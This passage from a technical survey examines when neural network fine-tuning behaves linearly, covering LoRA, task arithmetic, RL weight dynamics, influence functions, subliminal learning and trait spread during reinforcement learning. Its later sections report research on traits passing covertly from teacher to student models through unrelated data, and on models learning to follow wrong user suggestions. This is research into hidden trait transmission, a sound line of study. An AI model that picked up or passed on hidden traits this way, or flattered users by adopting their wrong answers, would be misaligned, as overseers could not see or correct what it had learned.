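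News classification was an exception, because the kernel solved the task but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. The paper suggests that the task needs only a small learning rate, but that the most accurate model used a larger one, which took it out of the linear regime. So a kernel that matches the final accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning followed the kernel.

### Low-rank adapters and larger language models

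The theory also offers an explanation for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. B starts random and A starts at zero. At initialization, the gradient for A is Bᵀ times the gradient for W, a random projection of it. The kernel consists of inner products between gradients, and random projections to enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products. LoRA therefore has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. Malladi and colleagues point out that this explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

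Later methods often take that for granted. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds an adapter by assuming that the linear approximation holds for pretrained language models, citing earlier experiments as support. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check for lazy training on LLaMA-3-8B, a model more than sixty times larger than RoBERTa-base, to support a theory of which token positions matter in fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) regularizes fine-tuning to make it nearly linear, then describes it with kernel regression. The regularization resembles the distance penalty that Plenk and colleagues used to keep wide classifiers in the linear regime. The paper shows that fine-tuning can be made nearly linear, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint.

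Results from a few dozen examples may not carry over to fine-tuning in practice. Developers often fine-tune on many thousands of examples, and in the image experiments the gap between a network and its linearization grew with the size of the training set. Fine-tuning can also use long steps, as in Kalra and colleagues' best mathematics runs on OLMo-2.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested linearity in larger vision models and got more complicated results. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on one task. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights can produce one model that handles all the tasks, and subtracting one can make the model forget a task. Linear fine-tuning could explain this, because the effects of the task vectors would then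 add up.

They fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. To test for linearity, they put each set of fine-tuned weights into the linearization around the pretrained weights. Accuracy on the individual tasks dropped significantly at every model size, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the linear regime. They then fine-tuned the linearized models directly. The table gives average accuracies for the smallest and largest models. For subtraction, the numbers are accuracy on the task the model should forget, so lower is better. The model must also keep at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet.

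| Model | Add eight vectors, small | Add eight vectors, large | Subtract one, small | Subtract one, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning of the linearized model | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Linearized fine-tuning worked best for combining tasks, although it was somewhat less accurate on each task alone. After the tasks were combined by addition, the small model kept 85.4% of its single-task accuracy with linearized fine-tuning, compared with 76.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. These figures imply average single-task accuracies of roughly 90% for linearized fine-tuning and 93% for ordinary fine-tuning.

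Linearization removes interactions between weights. In the two-weight network, whose output is uv, raising either weight alone by 0.5 from u = v = 1 raises the output by 0.5. Raising both by 0.5 raises it by 1.25, because the second derivative of uv adds 0.25. The linearized network lacks this term, so its output rises by only 1.

Even in a perfectly linear model, adding the vector for reading road signs does harm if it also changes the model's answers about satellite images. Task arithmetic therefore needs each task vector to change the model's output only on its own task's inputs, a property Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. Ordinary CLIP models approximately have this property close to the pretrained weights and lose it farther from them. Randomly initialized networks lack it, so it must develop during pretraining. Successful task arithmetic is therefore not evidence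 that fine-tuning was linear, although linear fine-tuning makes it work better.

### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for correct answers, seems to change the weights in a much simpler way than other fine-tuning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen Cai, Ding Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the total change ΔW in each weight matrix in at least eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of matrices ordered by size, each the product of one column and one row. They kept only the largest of these matrices, rescaled it to the size of the full ΔW and added it to the original weights. On average, this recovered about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. The same method did not work for supervised fine-tuning,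 which trains a model on written answers, or for distillation, which trains it to imitate another model.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also reports that including more components hardly changes performance. But the rescaling makes the largest component bigger than it was in the trained model, so the experiment does not measure how much that component contributed on its own.

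Yuchen Cai and colleagues also found that this leading component changes almost linearly during training. They took its direction at successive checkpoints and fitted a linear relation between the direction and the model's accuracy. The average R², the share of the variation that the fit explains, was 0.914. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the directions have thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints. Unless it is tested on checkpoints left out of the fit, a fit of this type would reproduce the accuracies almost perfectly even if the directions were independent random noise.

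Extrapolation is a better test. They used checkpoints from the first 40% of a run to predict the update that would give the final accuracy. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average scores on six benchmarks under three training algorithms.

| Algorithm | At 40% of training | Extrapolated from 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
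| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The extrapolation recovered nearly all of the remaining improvement in the first case, about two-thirds in the second and about half in the third. It may have benefited from information about the fully trained model, which a shortened run would not have, since the paper elsewhere defines relative accuracy by comparison with that model. Even so, the direction found early in training was clearly still useful later.

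A network can be nonlinear even when its training path is straight. In the two-weight network, training from u = v = 0.5 moves both weights by equal amounts at every step, so the path to u = v = 1 is straight. Yet the output gradient doubles in length along this path, and the kernel grows fourfold. A linearization at the start gives an output of 0.75 at the end of the path, but the true output is 1. Conversely, when a network is exactly linear in its weights, the path usually bends, because the weights finish moving in the steep directions long before the flat ones.

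Accuracy did not change linearly along the leading direction either. When Yuchen Cai and colleagues varied the size of the rescaled update, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full size. But accuracy is a poor measure of linearity, because it measures only whether answers are right and cannot exceed 100%.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens of a fixed set of reasoning texts during training. These changed nearly linearly with the number of steps, with R² values concentrated around 0.8. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Since the weights also moved almost linearly with the number of steps, the log-probabilities must have been roughly linear in the distance along the weights' path.

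An R² of 0.8 is compatible with a lot of curvature. A straight line fitted to the parabola y = x² between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94, although the parabola's slope goes from 0 to 2. An output can also be exactly linear along one path while its derivatives in other directions change. If u goes from 1 to 2 while v stays at 1, the output uv rises in a straight line, but its derivative with respect to v doubles. The kernel changes too, because it depends on the whole gradient.

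The better argument for linearity in reinforcement learning is that it moves the weights less. Yuchen Cai and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights by 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The error of a linearization grows roughly as the square of the distance the weights move, so with similar second derivatives it would be 100 to 10,000 times smaller after reinforcement learning. Whether that is small enough depends on how fast the gradients change. One could check with the test used on CLIP, by putting the final weights into a linearization around the original model and comparing the outputs.

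## What follows for theories that assume linearity

Researchers also use local expansions to explain what a trained model has learned. They trace an answer back to particular training examples, ask whether a tiny change to the weights matters, study how one model acquires another's traits, and predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will spread. Each of these analyses assumes at some point that a gradient, an output or a probability changes linearly with the weights.

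### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017.

Suppose training has reached weights θ* where the average loss over N examples has zero gradient. Removing an example z subtracts ℓ_z/N from that average, where ℓ_z is the loss on z. If the new minimum is at θ* + δ, the gradient of what remains must be zero there:

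g(θ* + δ) − ∇ℓ_z(θ* + δ)/N = 0

The linear step replaces g(θ* + δ) with Hδ and evaluates ∇ℓ_z at θ* instead of θ* + δ. This gives

δ ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓ_z / N

and the loss on a test example changes by about ∇ℓ_testᵀδ.

The formula is slightly wrong even when the loss is exactly quadratic. A model that predicts the same value for every input, with that value as its only weight, minimizes squared error when the weight is the average of the training targets. With five targets, removing one that is 10 above the average lowers the weight by 2.5, but the formula gives 2 because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. With 50,000 targets, the discrepancy would be negligible.

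The problems are more serious for the two-weight network, whose Hessian at u = v = 1 has a zero eigenvalue, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Practitioners usually handle this with damping, which adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue. Even with damping, the formula predicts that removing the network's only example changes nothing, because the network fits that example perfectly and ∇ℓ_z is zero. This is correct if training continues from u = v = 1, since without the example nothing moves the weights, but for the same reason it is wrong if training restarts from u = v = 1.5, where the weights would stay and the output would be 2.25 instead of 1.

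Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy also varied across test examples, and in some networks they were good only if training had used weight decay. Weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which limits how much H⁻¹ amplifies the flat directions.

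In 2022, Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues split the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Most of the gap came from starting the retraining from scratch instead of from the trained weights, from the damping, and from applying the formula before training had converged. Solving the linear system approximately and neglecting curvature terms in the linearization contributed much less.

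They then identified a question that the damped formula does answer. For squared error and one output per example, it is to minimize

(1/2N) Σᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θₛ))² + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² − ℓ_z(θ)/N

where θₛ is the trained weights. The sum keeps the outputs near their present values, the middle term keeps the weights near theirs, and the last term stops the network from fitting z. At θₛ the sum and the middle term have zero gradient, even if training stopped early. The Hessian of the sum is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G, because the output differences that would multiply the network's second derivatives are all zero. The linear step therefore gives

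δ ≈ (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_z / N

This is the formula people usually compute for neural networks. Bae and colleagues call the minimizer the proximal Bregman response function, and influence estimates matched it much better than they matched the results of retraining. So an influence function can help find mislabelled examples, or the examples a trained model relies on. But it poorly predicts how a model trained from scratch without those examples would behave, and adding higher-order terms would not fix that.

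### Differentiating through the run

To predict the result of retraining, one can expand around the whole run instead of its end point. Give example z a small extra weight ε in the loss throughout full-batch training. Every step then moves the weights by an extra −ηε∇ℓ_z. A displacement δ that already exists changes the next gradient by about Hδ, so the next step turns δ into (I − ηH)δ. Adding up the contributions of all T steps gives

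δ_T ≈ −ηε Σₜ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇ℓ_z(θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t of the real run. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. On a quadratic, the same algebra describes minibatch noise, as Bach (2026), in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*, shows: the noise from each step reaches the final weights multiplied by a power of I − ηH.

If H and ∇ℓ_z stayed constant, this sum would multiply the gradient along a direction with curvature h by (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ)/h. Over a long enough run, this factor approaches 1/h, as in the influence function, but flat directions may need more steps than anyone takes. With η = 0.01, 10,000 steps and h = 0.0001, the factor is 99.5, whereas 1/h is 10,000. The undamped influence function overstates the effect along this direction about a hundredfold because stopping early acts much like damping.

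The Hessians of a large run are too big to store, so practical methods avoid storing them. In 2024, Bae and colleagues divided training into a few segments and treated the Hessian and the gradients as constant within each. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, instead computes the exact derivative of one fixed run by working backward through it from saved checkpoints. Its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining without a small share of the data.

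Even an exact derivative gives only a first-order prediction, so it can fail when someone removes a large share of the data. It also applies only to a single run, with one set of initial weights and one order of examples. If the result of training responds erratically to small changes, the derivative may be correct but useless. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found this with some standard training routines and had to modify them to make the response smoother.

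### Small perturbations and the butterfly effect

The product of factors I − ηHₜ applies to any small change in the weights, whatever caused it. If someone nudges the weights by δ₀ and then repeats the run with the same batches, the distance between the two copies after T steps is, to first order in δ₀,

δ_T ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀) δ₀

If the same Hessian applied throughout, the nudge would grow exponentially along any direction with negative curvature or with curvature above 2/η.

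A changing Hessian can stop that growth. In the two-weight network at u = v = 1.5, a small difference between u and v grows by 12.5% on the first step with η = 0.1, but by only 46% over the whole run. The product of factors gives this 46% if each factor uses the Hessian at its own step.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how real networks respond to perturbation. They copied a network partway through training, perturbed one copy, and trained both with the same batches, augmentations and other randomness. Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They used the loss barrier on the straight line between the copies' final weights to judge whether the copies had separated.

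At the start of training, perturbing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale, or changing a single weight, was enough to produce a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect after 0.5% of the run, or about 125 steps. Halfway through, it took a perturbation of about 10% of the initial scale to produce any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order.

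The distance between copies did not grow exponentially over training, as it would in a linear system with constant growth factors. The average distance curves for different perturbation sizes also nearly coincided, which is stronger evidence against linearity. In any linear system, even one whose Hessian changes at every step, a perturbation that starts 100 times larger ends up 100 times larger. Even these small perturbations must therefore have left the range where the first-order formula holds.

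This does not rule out a brief burst of exponential growth at the start. A perturbation needs to grow by only 7.6% per step to become 10,000 times larger in 125 steps. Once the copies were far apart, the growth would slow, and the final distance between them would depend little on the size of the initial perturbation. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

These results also matter for influence functions. Removing one example slightly alters the first few updates, so a network retrained from random weights may well end in a different basin for reasons that have little to do with the example's content. Isolating the example's effect would require averaging over many runs or starting from a later checkpoint.

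Wider, shallower networks and a longer warmup made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers for perturbations at initialization. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the wide network was closer to the linear regime. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but more pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, a BERT model pretrained for 2 million steps had larger barriers after fine-tuning than the same model taken at 20,000 or 200,000 steps. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics. Barriers rose with the distance between copies in the image networks, but had little or no correlation with it in the language models. So even when fine-tuning with a few examples shows kernel behaviour, two fine-tuned models that are close in weight space may not lie in the same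 basin.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025. In one experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model that was fine-tuned on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

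They also proved a theorem about a student and a teacher that share their initial weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step δ_T on some loss L_T. The student then takes a small step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let J be the student's Jacobian on those inputs. If the outputs are linear in the weights over the teacher's step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ_T. For squared error, the student's step is then

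δ_S = ηJᵀJδ_T

and its inner product with the teacher's step is η‖Jδ_T‖², which cannot be negative. Since δ_T points down the gradient of L_T, the student's step also lowers L_T to first order, unless Jδ_T is zero. The student never needs to see the data that define L_T. Cross-entropy gives the same result with JᵀQJ in place of JᵀJ.

Adding a third weight a and a second output ua to the two-weight network reproduces this. The teacher and student both start with all three weights at 1. The teacher takes one step with η = 0.1 toward a target of 2 for uv, which raises its u, its v and its second output to 1.1. The student trains only on the second output. One step toward 1.1 raises its u and a to 1.01, so its uv also rises to 1.01. If the student trains until it matches the teacher's second output exactly, its uv ends at 1.049, just under a quarter of the way from 1 to the teacher's 1.21.

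The shared starting point is essential. A student that starts at u = a = −1 and v = 1 has the same second output, but imitating the teacher lowers its u to −1.01 and moves uv from −1 to −1.01, away from the teacher.

The experiments go well beyond the theorem's conditions. An instruction, rather than a gradient step, gave the owl teacher its trait, and the student trained for ten epochs on sampled text. A test on handwritten digits came closer to those conditions. Teacher and student started from the same random weights, and the student learned to match three extra outputs of the teacher on images of pure noise. It then classified more than half of the real digits correctly, although it had never trained on digit images or on the outputs that name digits. The effect disappeared when the two networks had different initial weights, as the linear argument suggests. But both networks had trained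 for five epochs. Their Jacobians could have changed a great deal by then, and the theorem no longer guaranteed the sign of the effect.

Later results make it doubtful that the theorem explains the language-model experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that transmission is strongest at intermediate ranks of the low-rank adapter and disappears with full fine-tuning. Transmission also depends heavily on context, and a student trained with a standard system prompt may show no trait when the prompt is absent. The theorem covers full fine-tuning but does not by itself explain why the effect disappears there. This finding does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only a direction, because the movement may be too small to notice. The paper's title is too sweeping, however, because training updated all of the digit student's weights without an adapter.

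The direction of transfer can also change during training. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies traits that pass to a student through a judge model's scores. In one run with a Qwen model, the paper's measure of the judge's alignment was negative early but rose to +0.06 at step 64 and +0.28 at step 79. An expansion around the starting weights would have given the wrong sign for the later part of that run.

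### Traits that spread during reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

A closely related decomposition shows how much of such an account can be exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response a score s for some trait and let T be the model's average score. Let ω be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. If a response keeps the same score, the average changes by

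ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where the averages are over responses from the model before the update. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and it holds for updates of any size. For example, if 20% of responses show a trait and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely, the covariance is 0.02 and the share rises to 22%. If the score itself depends on the model's internal activations, the equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], for the change in each response's score.

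The Price equation assumes nothing about linearity, but ω requires the probabilities after the update, so the equation is bookkeeping and not a forecast. A forecast needs an approximation. For a weight change δ, the usual first-order one is

ω ≈ 1 + δᵀ∇log π

where π is the probability of the response. Substituting this into the covariance gives ΔT ≈ δᵀ∇T. If the update is η∇R, where R is the expected reward, then

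ΔT ≈ η ∇Tᵀ∇R

A trait therefore spreads when the weight changes that raise the reward also raise the trait, even if the reward ignores it.

In the linear approximation, the contributions of different environments add up, so training on varied environments should favour traits that help in many of them. If training is spread evenly over ten environments, a strategy that helps equally in all ten gets as much push as it would if all the training took place in one, while a trick that helps in only one environment gets a tenth of the push it would get if all the training took place there.

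Over many updates, the first-order forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training raises z by 3. If p starts at 1%, the forecast is 4.0%, but the true value is 16.9%. The forecast is too low because it assumes p keeps rising at its initial rate, while the actual rate is proportional to p(1 − p), which grows as a rare trait becomes more common.

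Soubki and colleagues tested the exact equation in a small artificial problem with 8,192 pairs of prompts and responses, and then in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the model for 100 updates on multiple-choice arithmetic prompts in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded only correctness. They estimated ω for each update from the model's probabilities before and after, then used it to calculate how much more the model followed wrong suggestions. The sum of these calculated changes closely matched direct measurements from separate samples.

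This agreement shows that a modest number of samples can estimate the covariance, which is useful for monitoring. The agreement is not evidence that trait changes are linear, because the equation would be true whatever the update did. The experiment on internal traits trained only the layers above the one it measured, which made the second term zero by design.

Apollo Research reports that it verified trait selection decomposition in several reinforcement-learning pipelines. How much any such test shows about linearity depends on when its inputs were available. A prediction made from the gradients before an update tests the first-order approximation, while one that uses probabilities from after the update may only confirm a mathematical identity.

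### Checking a linear approximation

The simplest check of a linear approximation is to compare the predicted change in the loss with the actual change, for a step of the length that the theory needs. Comparing the losses themselves can hide the error. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.99, a prediction of no change is within 0.4% of the final loss but misses the entire improvement. Both changes should be measured on the same examples, or minibatch noise may be larger than the error. If the theory is about something other than the loss, such as a trait or the result of retraining, the comparison should use that quantity.

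A prediction can match the actual loss by luck at one step size, so it helps to also check how the error scales as the step shrinks. By Taylor's theorem, halving a small step on a smooth loss should reduce the error of a gradient-only prediction about fourfold and that of a quadratic prediction about eightfold. The table gives the error in the predicted loss of the two-weight network after one step from u = v = 1.5.

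| Learning rate | Gradient only | Quadratic with H | Quadratic with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.0192 | 0.0248 |
| 0.05 | 0.0481 | 0.00243 | 0.00855 |
| 0.025 | 0.0123 | 0.000307 | 0.00244 |
| 0.0125 | 0.00312 | 0.0000385 | 0.000648 |

At the largest step, the two quadratics look about equally good. Over three successive halvings of the step, the error with G falls by factors of 2.9, 3.5 and 3.8, approaching 4 instead of 8, because G omits part of the curvature. In a real network, the same pattern could also come from a mistake in the code for the second derivatives, or from a step that crosses the kinks of ReLU activations. At very small steps, rounding error dominates and the error stops falling.

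Correct scaling confirms the derivatives but doesn't show that the approximation holds for longer steps. At η = 0.4, for example, the quadratic with H wrongly predicts a rise in the loss. The equivalent check for a whole run is to shrink the initial perturbation tenfold and see whether the final difference also shrinks tenfold. The early perturbations of Kwok and colleagues fail this check.

Varying the learning rate gives a similar check for minibatch training. On a quadratic with noise of constant size, the weights fluctuate around the minimum, and their long-run average equals the minimum at any stable learning rate. Bach notes that on other strongly convex losses, the average is off by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate η when η is small. A difference between the averages at η and 2η therefore suggests nonlinearity, and doubling the average at η and subtracting the average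 at 2η cancels most of the error. These small-η results do not describe training at the edge of stability.

The last check is to expand again at a later checkpoint. In the example of a trait that starts at 1%, one expansion predicts 4.0% after z has risen by 3, while thirty expansions, each covering a rise of 0.1, predict 15.2%. The true value is 16.9%. If the coefficients have changed by the later checkpoint, as the alignment did in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis at the starting weights cannot describe the whole run. A chain of short expansions may still describe it, but cannot predict it in advance, because each expansion needs a checkpoint from the real run.
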